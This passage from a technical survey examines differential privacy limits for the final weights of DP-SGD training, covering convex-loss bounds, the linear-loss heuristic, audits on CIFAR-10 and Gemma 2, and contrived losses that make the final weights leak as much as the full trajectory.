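for E passes of k batches each. With k = 40, this gives ε of about 4.35, 5.6 and 7.8, almost the published values. The gain comes mainly from the other batches' noise between two uses of the same record, as in the √k rule. The 1 under the root is the price of a use on the final step, which no later noise covers. The comparison does flatter the new limit somewhat, because composition gets no credit for random sampling when the batch order is fixed.

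An auditor of such a model should compare the audited ε with the last-iterate limit. After 50 passes, an audited ε of 4 would be close to the most that any attack on the final weights could achieve, even though it is far below 30.51.

Another algorithm needs the intermediate models to stay hidden. In *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, Watkins and Arora (2026) study training in which the developer draws one random vector z at the start and adds it to the gradient at every step. Anyone who sees three successive models can subtract one update from the next, which cancels z and leaves an exact difference of gradients. Watkins and Arora prove a finite ε for the final model alone. The proof covers regularised logistic-type models and requires a minimum number of steps, after which the bound on ε approaches the known bound for fully completed training.

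### What has been proved with weaker assumptions

Once the weights stay in a bounded set, a limit that stops growing is easy to get, even for a neural network. Before the last step, two models are at most D apart. Clipped gradients can add at most 2ηC to that distance, and the step then adds noise of standard deviation ην. The final weights therefore satisfy

μ ≤ (D + 2ηC) / (ην)

for any loss and any number of steps. In the logistic example, with C = 1, this gives μ = 350. A useful result has to improve on this greatly, because composition there needs over 100 billion steps to reach the same value.

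Smoothness without convexity gives only a limited improvement. If each update can enlarge a gap by a factor r = 1 + ηM, the noise has to cover a growing gap. Even when the three rules are applied with the best split of the privacy loss, the part of the limit due to D has a floor equivalent to μ = D√(r² − 1)/(ην), however many steps the proof uses. This floor is about 35 with r = 1.01 and the other values from the example, and zero in the convex case, where r = 1. For r > 1, adding records does not lower the floor, although it does lower the limit given by composition.

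Several papers prove privacy limits for the last iterate without assuming that the loss is convex. Kong and Ribero (2024) allow the loss to curve downwards by up to a fixed amount, and cover clipped gradients and a fixed batch order. Chien and Li (2024) need only a smooth loss, or a gradient that satisfies the weaker Hölder condition, ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ M‖x − y‖^p with p below 1. Their limit has no formula and must be computed by numerical optimisation. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD*, give a formula for smooth losses. Its leading term, D²/η², and Kong and Ribero's are both of the same order as the one obtained from the last step's noise alone.

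Asoodeh and Diaz (2023) instead use the hockey-stick divergence, which gives the smallest valid δ for each ε. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (Bravo, Flores-Mella and Guzmán, 2025) reports that Asoodeh and Diaz's limit for DP-SGD levels off even for non-convex losses. As the last-step calculation shows, the limit is useful only if it levels off at a low enough value.

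Bravo and colleagues keep the convexity assumption but weaken smoothness. They describe an update by its modulus of continuity, a function that gives the largest possible distance between two models after a step, given their distance before it. For a convex loss with kinks, this function is √(distance² + (2ηL)²), so two models that almost coincide can end up 2ηL apart. Any step may open such a gap regardless of the number of records n, and the proof yields no improvement on composition even as n tends to infinity. Since they solve exactly for the best division of the privacy loss, this is a limitation of the method. It does not prove that hiding the models is useless for such loss functions. If the gradient satisfies the Hölder condition, the privacy bound does level off, after a longer burn-in.

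*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2026) extends the approach to training without gradients. Zeroth-order methods estimate the slope of the loss along K random directions by evaluating the model at slightly shifted weights. This saves memory, and others have used it to fine-tune language models with over 60 billion parameters under differential privacy. Earlier private versions added noise only along the chosen directions, which cannot cover a gap in any other direction. The new method also adds a little noise in all directions.

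The table lists the limits for weights in a bounded set. In the last row, p is the number of weights, R is the radius of the set, and Δ is the clipping limit on each estimated slope.

| Result | Assumption on the loss | Limit after long training | Does it beat composition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and Ribero | Smooth, limited downward curvature | Of order α(D + ηC/b)²/(η²ν²) | Only after extremely long training |
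| Chien and Li | Smooth, or Hölder gradient | Numerical | Depends on r and D; the floor above is a guide |
| Liang and colleagues | Smooth | Of order (α/ν²) × [(1 + ηM)²D²/η² + C²/(nb)] | Only after more than about n²(D/(ηC))² steps |
| Bravo and colleagues | Convex, Hölder gradient | As for smooth convex losses, plus an extra term | Yes, after a longer burn-in |
| Bravo and colleagues | Convex with kinks | No useful limit | No |
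| Chien and colleagues | Smooth and convex | Burn-in of order Rn√p/(KΔ) | Yes, after a burn-in that grows with model size |

In the logistic example, the threshold for Liang and colleagues' formula is over 60 billion steps. For the zeroth-order method, the burn-in is about 16 million steps, ignoring constant factors, for a model with a billion weights, 50,000 records, R = 10, Δ = 1 and K = 1,000. Its loss would also have to be convex. For non-convex losses, Chien and colleagues give only a numerical limit.

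### Why deep networks still depend on composition

All the useful limits above require convexity, which neural networks lack. Altschuler and Talwar note that the leakage keeps growing for some simple non-convex losses, so a proof for networks would need some other structural assumption. Even with such an assumption, three practical obstacles would remain.

The smoothness constant, M, is unknown. A proof needs a value of M that holds for all weights the training could reach and every record the training data might contain. Measuring curvature along one training run does not provide such a value, and the measurement would depend on private data. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, have kinks and therefore no finite M. For smooth networks, a safe value could be very large, and the requirement η ≤ 2/M would then force tiny learning rates and a burn-in of at least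 DnM/(2L) steps. Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, say that even for strongly convex losses, existing limits typically need strong curvature or a small M, or leave their constants unstated. Their own more precise analysis covers only least squares, and its step from an idealised process to actual training relies on a conjecture.

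Standard DP-SGD also does not project the weights, and a set wide enough to leave training undisturbed would be too wide to help. In the ResNet that Cebere and colleagues audited, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.005 per weight after 250 steps. Over 11 million weights, the noise alone puts two runs about 23 apart in Euclidean distance. A canary that enters at every step moves the model by 0.00008 a step, so it would need about 300,000 steps to cross a set of that diameter, compared with the 250 steps in the audited run.

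Clipping preserves smoothness, because it never makes a gradient change faster, but it can break the guarantee that a gradient step never moves two models further apart. For example, suppose the loss is the convex function (x² + 9y²)/2, the learning rate is 0.2, and the two models are at (9, 1) and (11, 2). An ordinary gradient step shrinks the distance between them from 2.24 to 1.79. If the algorithm first clips each gradient to length 1, the distance grows to 2.26. The loss is steeper in y than in x, so the second model's larger y makes clipping shrink its whole gradient more. It then moves less in x than the first model does, and the gap in x widens. Altschuler and Talwar point out that, in general, a clipped gradient need not be the gradient of any convex loss. They also list adaptive learning rates as an open problem, since early gradients then influence the size of every later step.

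In logistic-type models, a clipped gradient is still the gradient of a convex loss, because each record's gradient always points along that record's features and clipping changes only its length. This covers a developer who freezes a pre-trained network and trains only a final layer to separate two classes. With more classes, the argument no longer applies because the gradient's direction depends on the model's current predictions.

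Even in that favourable case, the gain depends on the training schedule. In Annamalai and De Cristofaro's last-layer audit, every record entered every batch and training was too short for a burn-in to matter. For a schedule like that, the convex theory gives almost no improvement over composition.

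## How much would the final weights leak if the loss were linear?

For deep networks, the proofs for convex losses do not apply, and the audits may be low only because the attacks are weak. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, took a third approach. They calculated exactly how much the final weights leak when every loss is linear, then used the answer as an estimate for networks, whose losses are not linear. (Steinke and Nasr also helped devise the one-run audit of 2023, which is a separate method.)

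### The theorem

A linear loss has the same gradient whatever the weights are, so a record contributes the same vector each time it enters a batch. Steinke and colleagues assume Poisson sampling with secret batches, and measure gradients in units of the clipping norm C. Their proof starts from the same total that the last-iterate auditor tested in the Gaussian model. Telling the auditor the initial weights and which other records were in each batch can only help, and it lets the auditor subtract those records' contributions. The remainder along the canary's direction is k, the number of batches that contained the canary, plus noise with standard deviation σ√T. Here k is random, whereas the auditor knew it in the Gaussian model.

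Each batch includes the canary with probability q, so k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in T tosses of a biased coin. The auditor has a single number y and must decide which of two distributions it came from:

with the canary: P = Binomial(T, q) + N(0, σ²T)

without the canary: Q = N(0, σ²T)

The larger y is, the more likely it is that the canary was present, so the best test is a threshold. Let c be the value of y that is exactly e^ε times as likely with the canary as without it. Then the smallest valid δ is

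δ = Σₖ Pr[k] × Pr[N(k, σ²T) ≥ c] − e^ε × Pr[N(0, σ²T) ≥ c]

A similar formula covers outcomes that are more likely without the canary, and the larger of the two values of δ counts.

The result is exact. If every other record has a zero gradient and the initial weights are zero, the final weights follow P or Q, so the auditor needs none of that extra information. No theorem covering all losses can therefore give a last-iterate ε below the linear value, because it would have to cover linear losses too. The linear value is a proven lower bound for the algorithm's worst case, but only an estimate for a particular network.

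### A thousand steps

With T = 1,000, q = 0.01 and σ = 1, the canary enters about 10 batches, give or take 3. Its total contribution is about 10, while the noise has a standard deviation of √1,000, or 31.6. If it entered exactly 10 batches, μ would be 0.32 and ε about 1.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The full formula gives an ε of about 1.3, because the canary enters more than 10 batches in some runs.

An auditor with every iterate runs a different test. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, set out the two distributions that standard accounting compares at each step: N(0, σ²) without the canary, and with it a mixture that is N(1, σ²) with probability q and N(0, σ²) otherwise. The auditor gives each update's value yₜ the score

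ln(1 + q × [exp((2yₜ − 1)/(2σ²)) − 1])

and adds up the T scores. An ordinary yₜ hardly changes the total, but an unusually large one adds a lot, because it suggests that the canary was in that batch. An auditor with only the final weights knows the sum of the yₜ, where the noise of a thousand steps hides any unusual value.

The table gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ for this example. The first row assumes exactly 10 insertions.

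| What the auditor knows | ε |
|---|---|
| Every iterate, and which batches contained the canary | 18 |
| Every iterate, but not the batches | Just under 2 |
| The final weights only | 1.3 |

In the earlier comparisons, where the auditor knew the batches, hiding the intermediate models would have divided μ by ten on a schedule this sparse. Here, keeping the batches secret has already removed most of the leakage, so hiding the models adds much less protection.

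How much access to the intermediate models adds depends mainly on σ. Over many steps that each reveal a little, the all-iterates test has μ of about q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1)), and the last-iterate test has μ of about q√T/σ. The first is 1% larger than the second at σ = 5, 31% larger at σ = 1, and 3.7 times as large at σ = 0.5. With heavy noise, no single update stands out, so the sum of the updates is almost as informative as the full list. The gap grows as the noise shrinks because an update that contains the canary becomes easier to pick out, which an auditor can only do with the intermediate models.

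### More steps can lower the estimate

Under composition, every extra step raises ε. The linear estimate can fall before it rises. Steinke and colleagues plot it for q = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, and their formula gives roughly these values:

| Steps | Average number of insertions | Standard deviation of the total noise | Linear estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 1.3 |
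| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 12 |

After one step, the canary is probably absent, but it is easy to see if present. After 100 steps, it has typically been inserted once, and the noise from the other 99 steps makes it hard to detect. From then on, the insertions add up in proportion to the number of steps T, while the noise grows only as √T, so the estimate rises again. Unlike the limits for convex losses in a bounded set, it doesn't level off.

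Steinke and Nasr's team also compare the estimate with full-batch training that has the same average step and the same noise in the weights. For full-batch training, μ is exactly q√T/σ, which gives the 1.2 in the first example. The full-batch figure is usually a little below the linear estimate, though not always. When q is 1, the linear estimate equals the standard ε, as expected for a record used at every step.

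### Why apply it to deep networks?

No neural network has a linear loss. A linear loss has no minimum, so training on one would keep pushing the weights in the same direction. "Heuristic" here means using a theorem's conclusion even though its assumption is known to be false. The resulting ε is not a guarantee, and Steinke and colleagues say it cannot replace a rigorous analysis.

They chose linear losses because existing audits have found the most leakage when the canary's gradient stays constant throughout training and does not affect the other records' gradients, and linear losses meet both conditions. They also point out that linear losses are the worst case when every batch is the whole dataset.

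The first reason concerns the attacks found so far. In a real network, later updates may shrink or amplify the canary's effect, and Steinke and Nasr's team themselves constructed artificial cases that leak more than the estimate. The heuristic assumes that leakage in ordinary training doesn't exceed the estimate by much.

If the assumption is sound, the estimate is useful because it takes almost no compute. A developer can calculate it before training, when choosing the batch size and noise. The audits that tested it took about 60,000 GPU-hours.

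### Audits on images

Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet, an image classifier, with a training recipe that reaches 79% accuracy at a standard ε of 8. For each experiment, the team trained 512 models with the canary and 512 without it, according to the main text, though an appendix gives 1,000 of each. The auditor saw only the final model. To get a lower bound, the team assumed the auditor knew q and T, estimated the noise multiplier from the attack's error rates, and converted it to ε.

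| Canary | Other training data | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in a single weight | CIFAR-10 images | Final value of that weight | Far below the heuristic |
| Gradient in a single weight | Zero gradients | Final value of that weight | Close to the heuristic, except after very few steps |
| Planted image | CIFAR-10 images | Loss on the planted image | Below the heuristic, but above the gradient attack on natural data |
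| Planted image | Blank images | Loss on the planted image | Higher than with natural images, still below the heuristic |

The close match in the second row confirms that the formula and the audit agree, but it does not test whether a network behaves like a linear model. The experiment simulated 100,000 runs with the canary and 100,000 without. The other records had zero gradients and the canary had a constant gradient, so the final weight follows P or Q by construction. The mismatch after very few steps is probably statistical, as Steinke and colleagues suggest. With q = 0.01 and 10 steps, about nine in ten runs with the canary in the dataset never use it.

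The first row seems to contradict Cebere and colleagues, whose single-weight gradients matched the accountant's bound on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The results differ mostly because the canary entered every update in their tight audits. Over 250 updates, it moved the weight by 250 units, against accumulated noise of about 63. In one setting of the newer tests, with q = 0.01 and σ = 1.1, the canary contributes only about 25 units over 2,500 steps, against noise of about 55. Even a perfect attack on a linear model could then certify an ε of only about 0.9 from 512 models on each side.

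Real gradients also interfere more in long runs. Suppose a network has three million weights, each batch has 500 records, and the records' gradients all push the chosen weight the same way. They would move it by up to 0.3 units a step, or about 700 over 2,500 steps. If this total varied by a tenth between runs, the variation would exceed the privacy noise. In a linear model the auditor can subtract the other records' contributions exactly, but in a network those contributions depend on weights the auditor never sees. In the ResNet that Cebere's team audited, the same calculation gives at most about 10 units over the whole run, compared with 250 for the canary.

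The two sets of results are therefore compatible. When Cebere's team inserted the canary only every 5 or 25 steps, their bounds also fell below the accountant's. The results differ on which canary works better when insertions are rare. Cebere's team still got higher bounds from gradients than from a mislabelled image, while the reverse was true in the newer tests. Cebere's auditor knew the batches and the initial weights, and scored the change in the weight from its initial value, which may explain the difference.

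### Smaller batches, same estimate

The team then varied the batch size but kept the number of passes through the data fixed, at 60 for the image models. They also audited Google's language model Gemma 2 after fine-tuning it for two passes on PersonaChat, a dataset of conversations. The canaries contained tokens from Gemma 2's vocabulary that never occur in PersonaChat, and the auditor measured how far the model's internal vectors for those tokens had moved. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

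| Model | Batch size | Heuristic ε | Standard ε | Audited ε | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 6.34 | 8 | 1.7 | 79.5% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | 7.0 | 12 | 1.8 | 79.9% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | 6.7 | 14 | 1.6 | 78.2% accuracy |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 6.0 | 8 | 2.1 | 24.3 perplexity |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 6.1 | 14 | 2.1 | 24.2 perplexity |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 6.0 | 26 | 2.0 | 24.8 perplexity |

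The team chose the noise for each batch size to keep the heuristic ε roughly constant, so the nearly flat heuristic column is not a finding. As Gemma 2's batches shrink from 2,048 to 512, the standard ε rises from 8 to 26, while the audited ε and the perplexity hardly change.

The formulas explain why the standard ε rises. With a fixed number of passes, a record enters the same number of batches on average, whatever the batch size. Quartering the batch size quadruples the number of steps, so halving σ keeps the total noise the same. An auditor of the final weights can then infer about as much as before, but an auditor who has every iterate sees each insertion of the record under half as much noise.

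### Are large batches necessary?

Developers who use DP-SGD usually choose very large batches. *VaultGemma* describes them as necessary for good performance, and the model's batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. Steinke and colleagues argue from their tables that such batches "may not be necessary for better privacy".

Räisä and colleagues separate two ways in which batch size affects training. The first is sampling error, the difference between a random batch's gradient and the gradient of the whole dataset, which larger batches reduce regardless of the privacy accounting. The second is the added noise relative to batch size, measured by the ratio σ/q. They prove that, for a fixed standard guarantee, the σ needed becomes proportional to q as the number of steps tends to infinity, so in that limit σ/q is the same for every batch size. In shorter runs, smaller batches need a larger σ/q,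 but the linear estimate almost removes this difference.

The argument matters in practice only if the extra noise is the main drawback of small batches, and other work suggests that it often is. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) justifies its method by noting that the added noise typically outweighs the sampling error. *Implicit Bias in Noisy-SGD* (2024) calls larger batches the most effective way to reduce the noise, but it also describes an ImageNet experiment where larger batches made the model worse when the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size stayed fixed. Large batches seem to help mainly because standard accounting allows relatively less noise when batches are large.

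Small batches sometimes do little harm to training, even under standard accounting. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) reports almost identical training curves for small image networks trained with a range of batch sizes at a standard ε of 3, with the noise and learning rate adjusted each time. This fits the finding by Räisä's team that σ becomes proportional to q sooner when ε is small. The case for relying on the heuristic is stronger at a larger ε, where the standard figure rises quickly as batches shrink.

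A linear loss would make the most difference for very large datasets that a model sees only a few times. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens. If training used all of them, each sequence entered about four of the 100,000 batches. In the linear model, the sequence contributes four against noise of about 194, which gives an ε of roughly 0.1 at the model's own δ, compared with the published 2.0. The difference persists despite batches of half a million sequences, because the dataset is so large that σ could still be as low as 0.614.

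A developer who chose small batches on this basis would be relying on an estimated limit instead of a proven one. Reducing Gemma 2's batch size from 2,048 to 512 would let training use less memory or fit the hardware better, but it would weaken the proven guarantee from ε = 8 to ε = 26, which is close to worthless. Whether the change weakens privacy in practice depends on how accurate the linear estimate is.

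### What the low audits can support

Steinke and colleagues point out that no audit of a realistic network exceeded the heuristic. But a weak attack would also stay below an estimate that is far too low. The standard ε and an arbitrary figure of 3 also lie above every audit in the table, so the audits can't show which of the three is closest to the truth.

The objection is stronger for images than for text because the shortfall is larger. If the CIFAR-10 models with batches of 4,096 leaked as much as the heuristic predicts, a perfect attack would certify an ε of about 5 from 512 models on each side. The audited ε was 1.7, so either these models leak much less than a linear model, or the attack misses most of the leakage. With only 128 Gemma 2 models on each side, a perfect attack would certify about 3.4, so the audited 2.1 is closer to the most the experiment could have detected.

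The same problem affects the comparison across batch sizes. An attack that recovers a small part of the leakage at one batch size might not detect an increase in the rest at another. The flat column of audited values shows that this attack gains nothing from smaller batches, but a better attack might.

Annamalai and colleagues also judge that audits that plant an example and use only the final model are still far from tight. They recommend working first on slightly stronger auditors, who can either insert gradients or see the intermediate models. Modi and colleagues call a privacy measure based on audits a "moving target" because new attacks can only raise it. An upper estimate that holds against today's attacks needs retesting whenever a better attack appears.

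Some evidence for the linear estimate doesn't depend on weak attacks. The federated-learning audit by Andrew and colleagues came close to the linear prediction, though it could not have detected amplification. The theorem also rules out a much lower universal limit. We still lack an attack on an ordinary network that deliberately uses the way later gradients respond to the canary. If the leakage measured by such an attack stayed below the heuristic, with enough models to detect a violation, that would be much better evidence than the present audits provide.

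Steinke and Nasr's team describe the heuristic as predictive of audit results, but in their tables it is about three to four times the audited value. It is more useful as a target. If auditors exceeded it on an ordinary network, they would show that nonlinear training makes the final weights leak more than they would under a linear loss. Theorists could turn the estimate into a guarantee for some class of networks by proving a bound that matches it.

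## Can the final weights reveal as much as the whole trajectory?

The final weights can reveal as much as the whole trajectory for some loss functions, but not all. With a linear loss, they contain only the sum of the updates, so an auditor can't tell which updates were unusual. Other losses can make later updates preserve that information. DP-SGD's guarantee covers every loss function, so one such loss rules out a theorem that lowers ε for all losses when only the final weights are released.

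### One weight for each step

Steinke and colleagues give the simplest example, to show where their own linear estimate fails. The model has at least as many weights as there are training steps. The canary's gradient is always 1 in the first weight and 0 elsewhere, and all other records have zero gradients. The loss also includes a regulariser, a term that depends on the weights but not on the data, so DP-SGD does not need to clip it. At each step, the regulariser has two effects:

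1. It multiplies every weight by a large constant v and moves the result one position along.
2. It sets the first weight to zero.

The same step adds 1 to the first weight if the canary is in the batch, and fresh noise to every weight. After training, weight i contains the noisy update from i − 1 steps before the end, multiplied by v^(i−1). Dividing by that factor gives the auditor a normally distributed value with mean 1 or 0 and variance

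σ² × (1 − v^(−2i)) / (1 − v^(−2))

Later noise has little effect because the stored value has already grown by the time the noise is added. With v = 10, the standard deviation is only 0.5% above σ. The auditor can therefore recover almost exactly the noisy updates that an auditor with every iterate would have. In the earlier example with a thousand steps, q = 0.01 and σ = 1, this raises the last-iterate ε from 1.3 to just under 2.

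No smooth regulariser could do this. The second derivatives of a smooth function are symmetric, so if the first weight affects the gradient of the second, the second must affect the gradient of the first equally. Here only one weight affects the other's gradient. Steinke and colleagues therefore allow any regulariser, including discontinuous ones.

### A running total in the digits of one weight

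*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) gets the same result with a single weight, no regulariser and ordinary clipping. An auditor with every iterate needs only one number, the sum of the noisy updates' scores, calculated with the formula from the thousand-step example. So the paper uses a loss that makes training calculate these scores and keep their running total in the higher digits of the weight, leaving the lower digits for the newest update.

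Ordinary records have value 0 and the canary has value 1. The learning rate and clipping norm are both 1. At each step after the first, the gradient function works as follows.

1. Decode: round the weight to the nearest 10 to get the stored total. The remainder v is the latest noisy update.
2. Test: calculate the score of v.
3. Encode: round the score up to two decimal places and multiply it by 1,000. The weight should rise by this amount and fall by v, which erases the old update.
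4. Share: divide the required change by N, the expected number of records in a batch, so that each record's gradient is small enough to escape clipping. Then add the record's own value, 0 or 1.

Suppose q = 0.1, σ = 1 and the weight is 1,202.3. The stored total is 1,200, which stands for 1.20, and the latest update is 2.3. Its score rounds up to 0.41, so the batch adds 410 to the weight and subtracts the 2.3, which brings it to 1,610. DP-SGD then adds new noise, plus 1 if the canary is in the batch. If the result is 1,609.3, the next step reads a total of 1.61 and a latest update of −0.7.

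When training ends, the auditor decodes the final weight in the same way, adds the last score and compares the total with a threshold. Apart from two small errors, this is the best test for someone who has seen every iterate. The first error comes from rounding and would shrink with more digits. The second occurs when noise is large enough to change the higher digits. At σ = 1 and without the canary, this requires noise beyond ±5, which happens about once in two million steps. For larger σ, Annamalai stores the total in the hundreds or thousands instead. Both errors can be made arbitrarily small, so no fixed improvement on the all-iterates ε can hold for every loss.

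The experiment used a dataset of ten billion zeros and a neighbouring dataset with one extra record, a 1. Annamalai trained 10,000 times, half on each dataset, at proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 10, using either 100 steps with q = 0.1 or 1,024 steps with q = 0.01. Averaged over five repetitions, the estimates from the final weight matched the proven values and sometimes slightly exceeded them. The estimates have no confidence intervals, so they are not formal lower bounds, and a slight excess does not mean the proof is wrong. Annamalai also compared whole trade-off curves. Even at σ = 0.5 and q = 0.01, where hiding the iterates helps a great deal if the loss is linear, the observed error rates followed the curve for an auditor who sees the whole trajectory.

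The dataset is huge so that random sampling causes little error. Sampling makes the real batch slightly larger or smaller than N, so the batch moves the weight slightly too far or not far enough. With N = 10,000, the batch size typically varies by 1%, so a planned change of 410 would be off by about 4, enough to obscure an update with σ = 1. With ten billion records and q = 0.1, N is a billion and the error is about 0.01.

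### Training records that maintain the storage

Steinke and colleagues also built a version that needs no regulariser and stores each step separately. The model has one weight per step, plus a counter from which every record can read the current step. At step i, the canary changes weight i by 1 if it is in the batch. All the other records are what the paper calls "repeaters", and their gradients do three jobs:

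- They reset the weights reserved for the current and later steps to zero, which removes accumulated noise.
- They compare the previous step's weight with a threshold and replace it with a large positive or negative number, as a mark of whether the canary seemed to be present.
- They renew all the earlier marks so that noise can't blur them.

The batch must be large enough to make these changes without clipping. Across 100,000 simulated runs, the lower bound from the final weights matched the standard analysis and exceeded the linear estimate. A mark contains less information than the noisy value it replaces, so in principle this design should fall slightly short of the proven limit unless σ is small. Annamalai's running total avoids that loss because it stores the score itself.

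### Smaller failures of the linear estimate

Two further examples show that the linear estimate can be too low even when the final weights reveal less than the trajectory. In one, a regulariser cancels the old weights at every step, so only the last update remains and the last-iterate ε is that of a single step. In the earlier example, the linear estimate falls from 4.3 after one step to 1.3 after 100, but with this regulariser the true value would still be 4.3 after 100 steps. A developer can guard against this case by taking the highest linear estimate over all shorter runs.

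That precaution isn't quite enough in the other example, where a quadratic regulariser shrinks the old weights but doesn't erase them. Steinke and colleagues calculated ε for three steps with q = 0.1, σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| Share of the old weights kept at each step | ε |
|---|---|
| All (linear loss) | 2.222 |
| Half | 2.274 |
| None | 2.182 |

Halving the old weights also halves the old noise, so the canary's most recent use stands out more clearly, while its earlier uses still leave some trace. Over a wide range of settings, however, the linear estimate was usually the higher of the two, and it was never more than 3% too low. This loss is smooth and convex, so the upper limits proved for such losses still apply. It shows only that a linear loss is not exactly the worst case when batches are random.

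### A canary used only once

Cebere and colleagues tested the case where hiding the iterates should help most, in which training uses the canary only at the first step. With constant gradients, μ falls towards zero as training continues. They asked how far other gradients could prevent this, and let the auditor design the loss landscape as well as the canary.

Their model has a single weight. After the first step, its value is normally distributed with standard deviation σC, around 0 without the canary and around C with it. From then on, the other records follow a fixed rule. If the weight is above C/2, they all push it up as hard as clipping allows, and otherwise they push it down. The threshold C/2 is the point at which a test of the first step has the lowest sum of false positive and false negative rates. Each later update thus drives the weight further towards the side on which the first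 step left it. (The formulas printed in this paper and in Annamalai's have the opposite sign. Here that would push the weight back towards the threshold and make the loss convex, which contradicts the paper's own description.)

The clipped gradients in a batch of B records sum to a vector of norm at most BC. Dividing by B gives an average gradient of norm at most C per step, while the noise has a standard deviation of σC/B. The ratio of the two is at most B/σ, so the outcome depends on the batch size relative to the noise multiplier σ.

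Cebere and colleagues ran this process for 25 steps, with batch sizes of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and noise multipliers from 1 to 8. With a batch size of 16, the audit matched the accountant's bound at every noise level, and larger batches gave the same result. With small batches and heavy noise, the audited ε fell at first, then settled at a positive constant below the bound.

Each run settles on one side of the threshold because the steady push eventually moves the weight too far away for noise to carry it back. Suppose B = 1 and σ = 8, so each push is an eighth of the noise. The first step gives μ = 0.125. Many runs cross the threshold during the next few steps before settling, and the canary makes them slightly more likely to settle on the upper side. If we treat the process as a random walk, an auditor who looks only at the final side gets a μ of about 0.033, however long training continues.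 With constant gradients, μ would be 0.025 after 25 steps and would keep falling towards zero.

Cebere and colleagues see an implication for machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a trained model. One proposed method is to continue noisy training without the record until its influence disappears. If that influence can level off above zero, this method cannot guarantee complete deletion for every non-convex model.

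The large-batch result looks stronger than it is because the equations, as printed, divide every update by B except the first. At B = 16, the combined noise from the 24 later steps therefore has a standard deviation only 31% of the first step's, and μ would stay within 5% of its starting value even with constant gradients. If the first update were also divided by B, a large batch would still keep the weight on its side of the threshold, but the later noise would obscure its distance from the threshold.

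The other detail is the Gaussian method, which could hide that blurring. At σ = 1, the side alone gives error rates of 31%, which the method converts into ε = 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵, even though the side alone can't support an ε above about 0.8. Cebere and colleagues checked the Gaussian fit in one of their settings and found the error negligible, but a plot of error rates is weak evidence about the fit at a δ that small. The large-batch conclusion doesn't depend on this experiment, because a loss that stores values in higher digits can preserve the first update in full.

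### How large must a batch be?

Annamalai's construction works only with large batches. At every step, the other records' clipped gradients must cancel the old noise and supply the new total, but they cannot add up to more than BC. In the example above, a change of about 408 requires at least 408 records. Cancelling the noise alone requires a batch size several times σ. Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai assumes large batches without saying so, and so overlooks a possible gain in privacy when batches are small. A theorem showing such a gain only for small batches would be compatible with Annamalai's result.

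The small-batch audits are evidence for such a theorem but do not prove it, because they show only that one landscape fails to reach the accountant's bound. Another might come closer. Cebere and colleagues compared their threshold with alternatives, but only in two-step runs and among rules that push the weight up on one side of a threshold and down on the other. A landscape with several weights, or a rule that changes as the weight moves away, might preserve more information. A proof would have to cover all of these possibilities and restrict the regulariser, since the example that gives each step its own weight leaves the regulariser unclipped and works at any batch size.

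Cebere and colleagues call small batches a practically important regime, but they found that the audit is already tight when the batch size B is twice σ. Their CIFAR-10 audits used batches of 128 with σ = 4, a ratio of 32, and VaultGemma's ratio was over 800,000. At such sizes, the other records could easily preserve a canary's trace if all their gradients contributed. Any extra privacy in ordinary training must therefore come from real gradients not doing this, and has little to do with batch size.

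Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, say that Annamalai's example does not contradict their limit for non-convex losses, because their proof requires the gradient to have some continuity, and Annamalai's gradient jumps wherever the rounding changes. But requiring continuity alone rules out few such examples. Cebere and colleagues note that the jump in their own landscape is not essential, and a steep slope in its place would have nearly the same effect. Chien and Li's limit would still hold for that slope, but it weakens as the slope gets steeper.

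### Could an ordinary network behave like this?

None of the three papers claims that the final weights of ordinary networks reveal as much as the whole trajectory. Annamalai leaves the question open and suggests that common losses, such as cross-entropy on a network with ReLU units, may have some unknown property that makes hiding the intermediate iterates worthwhile. Steinke and colleagues call their examples "highly contrived" and do not expect anything similar in real training. Cebere and colleagues think it unlikely that a single record could both produce the required gradient and steer the gradients of all other records, but they would like to know how far this is possible in common architectures.

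Tampered models meet part of the requirement. Besides the attack on DP-SGD described earlier, Feng and Tramèr built "data traps" into pre-trained image and text models. A trap is a unit that a single training record activates. The resulting update writes the record into the unit's weights and switches the unit off, so later records can't overwrite the stored one. They recovered recognisable images and nearly perfect sentences from the final weights after fine-tuning without privacy noise.

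A trap protects the stored record from other records' gradients, but not from noise. Under DP-SGD, every later step would add noise to those weights, which the trap would not remove. In the constructions where the final weights reveal as much as the full trajectory, the other records or the regulariser must counteract the noise throughout training. For an ordinary network to do the same, the gradients of thousands of unrelated photographs would have to respond to a displacement smaller than the noise around it, in the one way that preserves that displacement.

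A network can leak somewhat more than a linear model without any digits, counters or cooperating records. If a canary enters only at the first of 1,000 steps, as in the earlier case, and each later update stretches its displacement by 0.1%, the last-iterate μ is about 0.048/σ, which is 50% higher than the 0.032/σ for constant gradients. At a learning rate of 0.01, this requires the loss to have a curvature of −0.1 along that direction for the whole run.

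An auditor could look for such a direction by adapting the simulation that Cebere and colleagues use to find the weight that moves least. The auditor could run it from two slightly different starting points, see which displacements grow, and plant a canary along the one that grows most.

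## How far can a reported lower bound be trusted?

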